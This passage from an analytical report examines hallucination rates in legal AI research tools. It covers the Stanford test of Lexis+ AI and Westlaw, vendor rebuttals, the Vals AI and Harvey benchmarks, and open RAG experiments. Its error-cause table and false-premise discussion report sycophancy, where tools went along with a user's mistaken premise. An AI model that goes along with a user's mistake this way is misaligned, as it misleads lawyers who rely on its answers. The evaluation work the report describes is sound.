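"Accurate" means correct and grounded, and "incomplete" covers both refusals and correct answers without citations. The intervals account for chance in which questions the researchers chose, but not for grading mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary from the researchers' own university, gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34%, but the count is 66 of 202, or 32.7%.

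Lexis+ AI did best by a clear margin. It and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer. With only practice guides to search, it gave incomplete responses to 128 questions.

In a second chart, Magesh and colleagues count only direct responses. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate there is more than twice that of Lexis+ AI and about the same as GPT-4's. This chart has no printed numbers either, but excluding the tool's 128 incomplete responses leaves 74, of which 34 (46%) contained hallucinations. The same calculation gives 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 47% for GPT-4. If anything, these figures overstate the rate per answered question, because they also exclude correct answers that had no citations.

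A buyer who saw only the two 17% figures would have thought Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were equally safe. Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 (33% against 43%) also nearly disappears in this calculation, so that advantage came mostly from Westlaw giving fewer complete answers.

The tools also answered some questions very well. When a question assumed the wrong time limit for a type of False Claims Act lawsuit, Lexis+ AI flagged the mistake and cited the section of the code that Congress had since amended. Westlaw's tool correctly explained that the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid test for whether an invention is obvious.

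### Two errors in detail

Besides crediting *Luther v. Locke* to the fictional Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI wrote that the plaintiff had tried to appeal a decision by a Judge Ellis, as if Ellis were the author. A Judge Brinkema actually wrote the opinion, and Ellis had made an earlier ruling in the same dispute. The opinion wasn't notable either, since it was unpublished and had been cited only once outside the case's own history.

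Lexis+ AI failed both Wilgarten questions in the test, while Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 handled both correctly. GPT-4 had no database to search, which suggests that the search result caused Lexis+ AI's errors.

Two products gave the outdated answer about abortion restrictions described in the first section, but in different ways. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court barred states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis. Lexis+ AI took the old test from *Reynolds*. Ask Practical Law AI found relevant sources but still got the law wrong. It cited three practice guides that all discuss the reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

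A user could have caught the second error by reading the titles of the sources. The Lexis error was harder to catch because *Reynolds* itself was still good law. The question's wording may also have contributed, since asking when the undue burden standard applies suggests that it still does. The researchers tried this question on Lexis+ AI before the formal test and left the answer out of their counts.

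### What caused the errors

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and assigned one or more likely causes:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval: the search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: the source did not govern the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
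| Reasoning error: the model misread or misapplied the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These figures are shares of each product's hallucinated answers, and Westlaw's tool had almost twice as many of those as either of the others. Poor retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 13 from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to about 10 and 40, respectively. Nearly all of the difference between these two products therefore came from how the model used what the search had found.

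Several of the Westlaw errors were elementary. The tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. Another answer described a Nebraska court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. The tool appears to have run on GPT-4. Later models reason much better, so such errors have probably become less common, and they may have declined more than retrieval errors.

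In one example of inapplicable authority, Lexis+ AI was asked about certain deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, and it described and cited a case about tax court deadlines. In a different answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck down that law.

Twenty-two questions contained a false premise, but sycophancy, or going along with the premise, was rarer than one might expect. When the researchers asked for a case showing that negligence by the government can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI answered that only intentional interference can. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on only one of the 22 questions, mostly because it refused to answer them.

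### The companies' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access. Critics objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). A Thomson Reuters spokesperson agreed, saying in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research in primary law (cases and statutes) and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work".

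The company then gave access to the right tool, which was accurate twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated twice as often. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) covered the new results in June.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied on a Thomson Reuters blog. He praised the study's aim but wrote that its results differed dramatically from the company's own. Thomson Reuters had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements, and found it approximately 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors partly because it included types of question that the company rarely or never sees. He conceded that the product could be more explicit about its limitations and called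 for third-party evaluation.

Having two lawyers grade every answer is more thorough than the study's method, which used one grader for most answers. But Dahn did not publish the questions, the answers, the exact number of either, or the rule for calling an answer accurate.

LexisNexis published even less. Jeff Pfeifer, speaking for the company, responded that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, according to Law360, but gave no rate or method. The company also promoted the study's comparison with its competitor in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, a post about the study's first version. Accepting the ranking while rejecting the rates can be consistent, since hard questions could raise both products' error rates. But LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate responses as Ask Practical Law AI, and that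 result depended heavily on how seldom Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer.

### Where the gap could come from

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the company's 90% accuracy figure with the study's 42%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If Thomson Reuters used 300 questions, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for its figure would be 86% to 93%, and the upper limit of the study's interval is 49%.

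Part of the gap could come from how accuracy is defined. The 42% is the share of all questions that Westlaw's tool answered correctly with proper citations. Excluding incomplete responses raises its accuracy to 56% (85 of 151). Counting every response without a hallucination as accurate, including refusals, raises it to 67%. That is the most generous reading the published labels allow, and it still leaves a gap of 23 points.

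The word "hallucination" also caused confusion. One Thomson Reuters executive, as the first section explained, seemed to use it only for invented authorities. Another had defined hallucinations in a December 2023 press release as plausible responses that are "completely false". Many answers that the study counted as hallucinations would not qualify under either definition. But the difference in definitions doesn't explain the 90% figure, because that figure measures accuracy. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred the word "errors" because people often take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication, and customers care just as much about real cases that are wrong for the question.

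Dahn's own explanation was the query mix. The study's appendix has counts for each type of question, so it is possible to see what happens if the unusual types are removed. These are the hallucination rates by group:

| Group | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
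| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Customers presumably don't ask questions with false premises very often, and a lawyer can look up facts such as the author of an opinion without AI. But Westlaw's tool hallucinated least on these two kinds of questions. Without them, its hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37%, and its accuracy rises only from 42% to 45%.

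Westlaw's tool also hallucinated on 9 of the 20 requests for well-known rules, which look like ordinary research questions, while Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of them. Excluding the false-premise questions, Westlaw's tool was accurate on at most 60% of any type, so no reweighting of those types could produce 90%. Some types had only ten questions, so the individual figures are rough. Still, the query mix could explain most of the gap only if customers' questions were much easier than the study's or of a different kind. That is possible, but only Thomson Reuters has the records to show it.

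Credit for partly right answers could matter more. Dahn divided errors into wrong references in otherwise correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and entirely wrong answers, which he called quite rare in the company's testing. The study counts all three as hallucinations. If Thomson Reuters' lawyers passed answers whose main point was right, their accuracy figure would be higher than the study's for the same answers. To reach 90% on the study's questions, they would have had to pass every incomplete response and about 46 of the 66 hallucinated ones.

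In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues print, the tool's answer was the opposite of what a court had decided. The printed extracts are too short to show how much of each answer was right. But the researchers have published half of the questions, with the tools' answers and the grades, so a lawyer could regrade the Westlaw answers in that half and count how many had only a minor error.

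The product version probably explains little of the gap for Westlaw. The researchers tested its tool in late May, and Dahn replied about two weeks later without mentioning an update. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) reported that the company had confirmed the tool used Casetext's innovations, so it was not technology left over from before Thomson Reuters bought Casetext. The version could matter more for LexisNexis, which released a second generation of Lexis+ AI after the researchers had finished their runs in April. Pfeifer's data might have come from either version.

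The public record therefore rules out chance as an explanation for the gap, and shows that refusals and the study's unusual questions explain only part of it. Regrading the published answers could show how much of the gap depends on minor errors. Only the companies can reveal what their customers ask, which versions they tested and which errors their own graders accepted.

### Whether the errors matter to users

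Dahn later made a different argument, which would hold even if the study's rates were right. He wrote that a single error percentage does not distinguish a long, useful answer with one bad footnote from an answer that is wrong throughout. He thought most errors do little harm because lawyers have to read the primary sources anyway and can then easily spot a wrong reference. Most lawyers who tried the tool before launch wanted it immediately, despite occasional errors.

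Some of the study's examples support him. Anyone who opened *Byrd v. State*, for instance, would learn that the camping law was no longer in force. But Magesh and colleagues, like Alexander in the previous section, argue that subtle errors can be more dangerous than invented cases, and the *Reynolds* answer supports them. In another answer, Westlaw's tool credited the Ninth Circuit with a three-judge ruling that a larger panel of that court had overruled.

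Both sides agree that users must check the answers, but they disagree about how much benefit remains after checking. Dahn accepted that even a 1% error rate would mean checking every answer, but he believed that AI-Assisted Research still saved hours. Customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024. If 90% of the answers were accurate, about 150,000 had errors, and the harm depended on how many of the lawyers who received them checked.

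### What the rates can be used for today

Magesh and colleagues warn that their figures are not the error rate in everyday use. They made the questions hard on purpose, because lawyers need research most on hard questions and because the vendors had claimed to avoid hallucinations altogether. Only the vendors know what customers ask. However, Magesh and colleagues write in the abstract that the tools "each hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time", which could lead readers to take the figures as an everyday error rate.

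The authors list other limits. The test was small, with two hundred questions and three products, and it covered only questions typed into a chat window, not tasks such as drafting a memo. A product can answer the same question differently the next time, and the responses of Lexis+ AI in particular changed during the study. The study counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although it might still give a lawyer a useful start. Despite the errors, the authors thought the products could be valuable as a first step in research.

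The results are also old. Charlotin, in his 2026 review for LLRX, calls the study very nice but outdated, and describes people who still cite it against vendors as "foolish and cringe". He argues that it was already behind the technology when it came out, and that both legal tools and general models have become much better since. Another LLRX article, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), also urges caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products.

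Charlotin is right about the rates, because a lawyer who writes in 2026 that Westlaw's AI hallucinates a third of the time is describing how a May 2024 product handled deliberately hard questions. But his article contains no new rate for Lexis or Westlaw, so readers can't tell from it how far their errors have fallen. He also rejects the claim that better models or search have ended hallucinations, and notes that the vendors could not dispute the study's main finding that their tools sometimes hallucinated.

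That finding doesn't depend on the query mix. Although hard questions are a poor basis for estimating the everyday error rate, they can fairly test a promise that errors do not happen, and the best product's 34 hallucinated answers refute that promise. The study also showed that a tool can search a large, well-kept legal database, link to a real case and still get the law wrong. Newer products may do this much less often, but a buyer can't rule it out just because a product has a good database and links to real cases.

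Someone could repeat the test on today's products. Magesh and colleagues have kept a random half of the dataset private so developers cannot train models on it. But in 2024 they had to type all 202 questions into the vendors' systems. The vendors may therefore still have the private half in their logs, and a better score now could partly reflect fixes for those questions.

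## Comparisons run with the vendors' consent

After the test by Magesh and colleagues, Thomson Reuters called for third-party evaluation. The best-known attempt in law comes from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems and includes a vendor's product only if the vendor agrees. In its October 2025 study of legal research, AI products scored higher than lawyers. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and the scores are not hallucination rates.

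### How the Vals study worked

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compares three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. A group of American law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions, with reference answers and the sources they expected. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. Questions also included instructions on where to look ("Search California primary law"), which made the search easier than when a user doesn't know where the answer is.

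In July 2025, Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times to allow for variation in the answers. The report doesn't specify which of those answers the graders saw. If a product invents a case in one answer out of three, the error counts only if the graders saw that answer.

The graders were lawyers and law librarians who didn't know which product or person had written each answer. At least two of them scored each answer, and a third checked any score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, authoritativeness (the quality of the cited sources) 40%, and appropriateness (whether a lawyer could send the answer on unchanged) 10%.

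The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy, the legal products scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%, according to LawSites. The lawyers scored 68% on authoritativeness, according to *Alexi* (2025), Vals AI's separate report on the product of that name.

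### Why these scores are not hallucination rates

Graders gave each answer up to 3 points for accuracy. An answer got 3 if it had no factual errors, 2 if it reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions, and 1 if its errors or omissions cast doubt on the whole answer. Wrong or missing answers got 0.

An accuracy score of 80%, or an average of 2.4 points out of 3, doesn't show how many answers contained a factual error. A product would get that average if 40% of its answers earned 3 points and 60% earned 2. The share of answers with a factual error could then be anywhere from 0%, if every lost point was for an omission, to 60%, if every lost point was for a factual error.

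The authoritativeness scale has the same problem. An answer gets 1 point out of 3 if it includes some of the expected citations along with others that don't support it. It also gets 1 point if a statement simply lacks a citation it should have. Here is how Vals AI's weights would treat some invented answers:

| Invented answer | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted score | Hallucination? |
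|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but one citation does not support it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 73% | Yes |
| Correct, but one statement lacks a citation | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 73% | No |
| Right conclusion and sources, one small factual error | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 83% | Yes |
| Right conclusion and sources, one omission | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 83% | No |
| No response | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0% | No |

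A product could therefore put a false citation in every answer and still score 73%, four points above the lawyers. That almost certainly didn't happen, but the overall scores can't rule it out.

The graders also worked from the firms' reference answers so that they wouldn't have to research the law themselves. This saved a lot of time, but it made them more likely to miss a false statement on a point the reference answer didn't cover.

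*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes grading every important legal claim separately. The grader would check whether the cited authority exists, applies in the right jurisdiction, is current, has the legal status the answer gives it and supports the claim. Vals AI's graders checked for much the same things, but the study combined them into one authoritativeness score per answer. If the graders had recorded results for each claim, Vals AI could have published a claim-level rate from the same grading work.

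Refusals and technical failures also complicate the scores. Counsel Stack failed to respond four times and Midpage three times for technical reasons. Midpage and ChatGPT each returned eight messages that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi returned two. ChatGPT often then answered from its training, which could earn it some points. The scoring could therefore reward a guess over a refusal, although a careful lawyer might prefer the refusal.

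The lawyers' lower scores don't show that they made more false statements, either. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks they lost points mainly because their answers were short. On the FTC question, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products 80% to 100%, largely because the lawyers left out the exceptions. But on a question about unlicensed brokers that used "sponsor" in its financial sense, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products 3% to 80%. Some of the products treated it as a question about real estate.

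One of the report's comparisons with the lawyers is hard to reconcile with the rest. Vals AI found that the AI products led by an average of 31 points on the 150 questions where they did better, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. These numbers imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the actual gap was between 5 and 9. Vals AI may have calculated the margins in a way it doesn't explain.

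The vendor Alexi (2025) advertised an "8% higher rate of valid primary law citations than ChatGPT", but the study reports no such rate. The claim probably comes from the authoritativeness scores, 75% for Alexi and 70% for ChatGPT, which also reflect how strong the sources were and whether any were missing.

### Who stayed out

The largest vendors were originally involved in Vals AI's study of legal AI tools. LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* listed Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Harvey, vLex and a smaller company, Vecflow, as collaborators. Vals AI's first report came out in February 2025 and covered tasks such as summarising documents and searching company filings. LexisNexis withdrew from that report. Vals AI moved legal research to a separate report, which would cover all the same vendors, plus Lexis+ AI, according to Legaltech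 Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*.

According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the Vals AI benchmark and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Vals AI's terms allow any vendor to withdraw its product before the results come out.

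Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reported that at least one big vendor took part and then decided not to make its results public. It didn't name the vendor, and it is unclear whether it was vLex.

If low scorers withdraw, the published average goes up. Suppose six products score 82%, 79%, 76%, 72%, 66% and 57%, for an average of 72%, and lawyers score 69%. If the two lowest-scoring products withdraw, the published average rises to about 77%. The published results would also show every AI product beating the lawyers, although two of the six scored lower than the lawyers.

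Withdrawal can inflate the average score even when all the products are equally good. Suppose six products would each score 75% over a very large number of questions, but on one set they happen to score 79%, 77%, 76%, 74%, 73% and 71%. If the three below 75% withdraw, the rest average about 77%. On a new set of questions, they would probably average about 75%.

Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme case in *There is no free benchmark*. Chatbot Arena, which ranks general models by users' votes, let a few favoured developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. A developer can gain several points this way from luck alone.

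Nobody outside Vals AI and the vendors can tell how much withdrawal changed the 2025 results. The four published products averaged about 76%. If one withdrawn product had scored 60%, the average of all five would be about 73%, still above the lawyers' score. A withdrawn product could also have scored well. Artificial Lawyer suggests that a big company has more to lose from coming even one point behind a small rival, and that some vendors complain that results are out of date by the time they appear. That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the companies that stayed in.

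The absence of the market leaders matters more to a buyer than a few points on the average, because a firm choosing between Lexis and Westlaw learned nothing about either from this study. Alexi used the absences in its marketing, writing that many companies "chose not to be tested".

Vals AI also discloses that it has "a customer relationship with one or more of the participants", without naming them. An evaluator that earns money from a vendor has a reason to please that vendor. Blind grading by outsiders limits how much Vals AI could favor a customer, but Vals AI still chooses the questions, the scoring rules and the terms on which vendors can withdraw.

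### What consent makes possible

Vendors' consent solves some of the problems that Magesh and colleagues ran into. They pasted in every question by hand, while Vals AI made at least 600 submissions per product, mostly through direct software connections it had checked with the vendors beforehand. Repeating every question would be very slow without that access.

Consent also helps the evaluator test the right product. Thomson Reuters could object that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for research in primary law. Vals AI tested each product with the vendor's approval, on work the product was designed for, so a participant could not easily make the same complaint. The study still tested a narrow range of uses, without follow-up questions, special features such as workflows for comparing the law of all 50 states, or research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant working with Vals AI,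 told Artificial Lawyer that research for court filings is where the big problems with public chatbots have occurred.

A vendor that agrees to a test knows it is coming and could prepare for it. Vals AI therefore did not give vendors the questions in advance. But the questions went through the vendors' systems during the test, as did those of Magesh and colleagues, so later tests can't assume that vendors haven't seen them. A vendor could also supply a better version of its tool than the one customers get. Guha and colleagues note that the model Meta entered in Chatbot Arena differed from the one it released. An evaluator can guard against this by repeating some questions through an ordinary customer account.

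Vals AI accidentally tested how the products handle a false premise when one of its questions named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products detected the mistake and answered under the correct law, as did the lawyers. Vals AI found the error too late and dropped the question. One question proves little, but a test run with the vendors' consent could easily include more false-premise questions, like those Magesh and colleagues wrote deliberately.

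### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey built a test of longer assignments and released part of it for free. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, an AI agent gets a short instruction and a folder of client documents and must produce a piece of legal work. One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent must search a folder that may include irrelevant documents, find the contracts that a change of owner would affect, and write a memo on the risks.

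The memo must meet 57 criteria, such as pointing out that one licence would stop being exclusive after the sale. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the deal. This is compatible with Toulme's 60% threshold for a helpful answer, since a draft can help a lawyer without being ready to send to a client.

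Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran its own version in July 2026 on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that the best of 28 models, Claude Fable 5, completed 14.2% of the tasks, or 17 of 120. Thirteen models completed none. Yet Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual criteria. If a task has 60 criteria and the model meets each with a probability of 93.6%, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

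0.936⁶⁰ ≈ 1.9%.

The actual share was much higher, probably because missed criteria clustered in the harder tasks.

So the other 86% is not a hallucination rate, because a model could fail a task by leaving out one deadline or, in this version, by giving the file the wrong name. Some tasks may also have been impossible to pass. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no model could meet, and under the all-or-nothing rule, missing any one of them failed the whole task.

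The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, built with Harvey, does count hallucinations. It compares each piece of work with the documents the model received. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the top score in early December 2026, at 20.8%.

Vals AI runs the same benchmark without that penalty, on Harvey's own software. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08% of tasks and 96.3% of criteria. Some models appear in both rankings:

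| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Tasks completed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
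| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Wonder completed more tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra in Vals AI's version and fewer in the version that penalises hallucinations. The penalty probably explains part of this reversal, since Muse Wonder had about 15 times as many material hallucinations as Astra. But the two versions also use different software and graders, and Vals AI warns against comparing their results. Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better with the penalty than without it, despite hallucinating often, so the penalty can't be the only difference.

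The Artificial Analysis figures alone show that a buyer who compares only task scores could pick the model with the most hallucinations. Of the top 15 models, Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest task score, meeting 96.0% of the criteria, but also the most material hallucinations, at 1.68 per task.

One task can contain several hallucinations, so the hallucination figures don't show what share of answers contain one. Three language models grade the work, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis reports finding minimal bias among the graders in favour of their own makers' models. The check covers only the supplied documents, not searches of a large legal database.

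Both rankings cover models, though Astra for Law is a partial exception. It combines GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. Only selected firms could use it when it launched in September. A buyer of Harvey or CoCounsel can ask which model the product uses and look up that model's score, but the product's own search, instructions and checks could make its results better or worse.

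The company that wrote the test and one of the companies running it also share investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $40 million investment in Vals AI in August 2026, and Sequoia had invested earlier, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Both firms took part in Harvey's latest funding round, as Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. This is no evidence of bias, and Harvey's own product isn't in the ranking, but a buyer should know about the connection.

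### Later tests in law and finance

Vals AI's newer legal tests don't fill the gap left by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) tests models on 262 questions about American immigration law, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, 75.44%. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 models on civil legal problems, in which they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.

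Vals AI's Legal Research Bench tests something closer to what the vendors sell. Riley reports that Astra for Law passed the correctness check on 54% of 200 private questions, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. OpenAI chose this benchmark for its launch and published the scores itself. The difference in scores suggests that a good legal index is worth having even with a strong model. The questions and scoring differ from those in the 2025 study, where ChatGPT was 80% accurate, so the lower figure of 54% doesn't show that the technology got worse.

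In finance, Vals AI ran Thomson Reuters' Thomson model on its finance benchmark, but this also tested a model rather than a research product. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announced a test with Vals AI in November, again of general-purpose models. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparison of financial research products, such as AlphaSense's Generative Search and Bloomberg's ASKB, run with the vendors' consent.

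## Experiments on legal systems that researchers can open

Magesh and colleagues partly had to guess why the commercial tools made errors, because they could not see how the tools worked inside. Researchers who build their own systems can read every passage the model received, replace the search while keeping the model, and run the same question again. But these systems are usually simpler than the ones law firms buy.

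### Changing one part at a time

For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 hard questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They tried to choose questions that only one of the 4,876 passages in a legal guide could answer. They tested every combination of three embedding models for the search and two language models for the answers.

| Embedding model | Right passage found | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: unsupported | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: unsupported |
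|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 93% | 3% | 95% | 5% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76% | 13% | 77% | 4% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 73% | 18% | 75% | 8% |

An answer is "unsupported" if the retrieved passages do not support it, which is how Butler and Butler define a hallucination. Their definition includes correct answers that lack support and excludes false answers that faithfully repeat an irrelevant passage.

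Changing only the search moved correctness by about 20 points for both language models. Bad search results also raised GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 3% to 18%. Gemini's rate stayed between 4% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions.

Butler and Butler conclude that search matters more than the choice of language model. But they compared only two language models, both strong, so a weak one might still do badly with good search. They work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2. They used GPT-5.2 to grade the answers, and have released the questions and code so others can check the result.

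Researchers can also change the text of the law they give a model. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, took questions from Thai court decisions and gave models either the statute in force at the time or the current version. In one 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected her claim because the law did not list siblings as heirs, but an amendment in 2015 added them. One model reached the same conclusion as the court when given the old text, but put the claimant first in line when given the new one.

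Across 13 models, reading the wrong version lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 when the amendment had changed the relevant rule. The models' scores for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker that compares section numbers would therefore miss most of the effect.

A legal tool's search sometimes fails to find the right authority and returns only near misses. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do in a similar situation, using multiple-choice questions about what a court cited a case for. Demir removed the correct option from 1,670 questions and added "none of these". Six language models still picked a wrong option on 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best models may do better.

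### Eight systems on two collections

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) give the most detailed error counts in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*. They combined two search methods with four language models and tested the eight resulting systems on two laws. These were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, which they call CIVIL, in French.

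In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their systems by cutting each law into overlapping chunks of 600 tokens (roughly 450 English words) and giving the model the ten best matches for each question. The two search methods were BM25, which looks for shared words, and E5, which uses embeddings. The four language models, all old by now, were GPT-4, GPT-5 and the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 wrote the 317 questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them. Each system answered each question once.

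A program called RefChecker then split each answer into short factual claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinated and the percentage of answers that contained hallucinations. The "expert" columns show the percentage of answers for a second set of questions, discussed below. Mixtral was not tested on that set.

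| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | GDPR: expert | CIVIL: claims | CIVIL: answers | CIVIL: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 4.6 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 3.4 | 20.1 | – | 16.4 | 41.1 | – |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Llama | 9.5 | 48.3 | 25.4 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
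| E5 + Mixtral | 4.7 | 21.5 | – | 4.7 | 13.7 | – |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

On the main questions, the answer-level rate ranged from 8.3% to 48.3% and the claim-level rate from 1.2% to 17.9%. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rate on both laws. On GDPR, its claim-level rate was about a third of the rate for E5 with Mixtral, but its answers contained about three times as many claims (an average of 17.9, compared with 6.0), so the two systems had nearly the same share of answers with a hallucination.

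The published counts for all eight systems add up to 654 bad answers, of which 397 (61%) had only one unsupported claim. The highest count was nine, in one answer from E5 with GPT-5. A single unsupported claim does less damage than nine, but it can be harder to find, especially in an answer with 17 sound ones.

These rates measure whether the retrieved passages support the model's claims, which doesn't guarantee that its answers are legally correct. On GDPR, only about half of the claims from BM25 with GPT-5 matched the reference answer. Nearly all the others had support somewhere in the retrieved passages, so they didn't count as hallucinations. Many were probably harmless extra detail, but a claim taken from an article that doesn't apply to the question would also count as supported.

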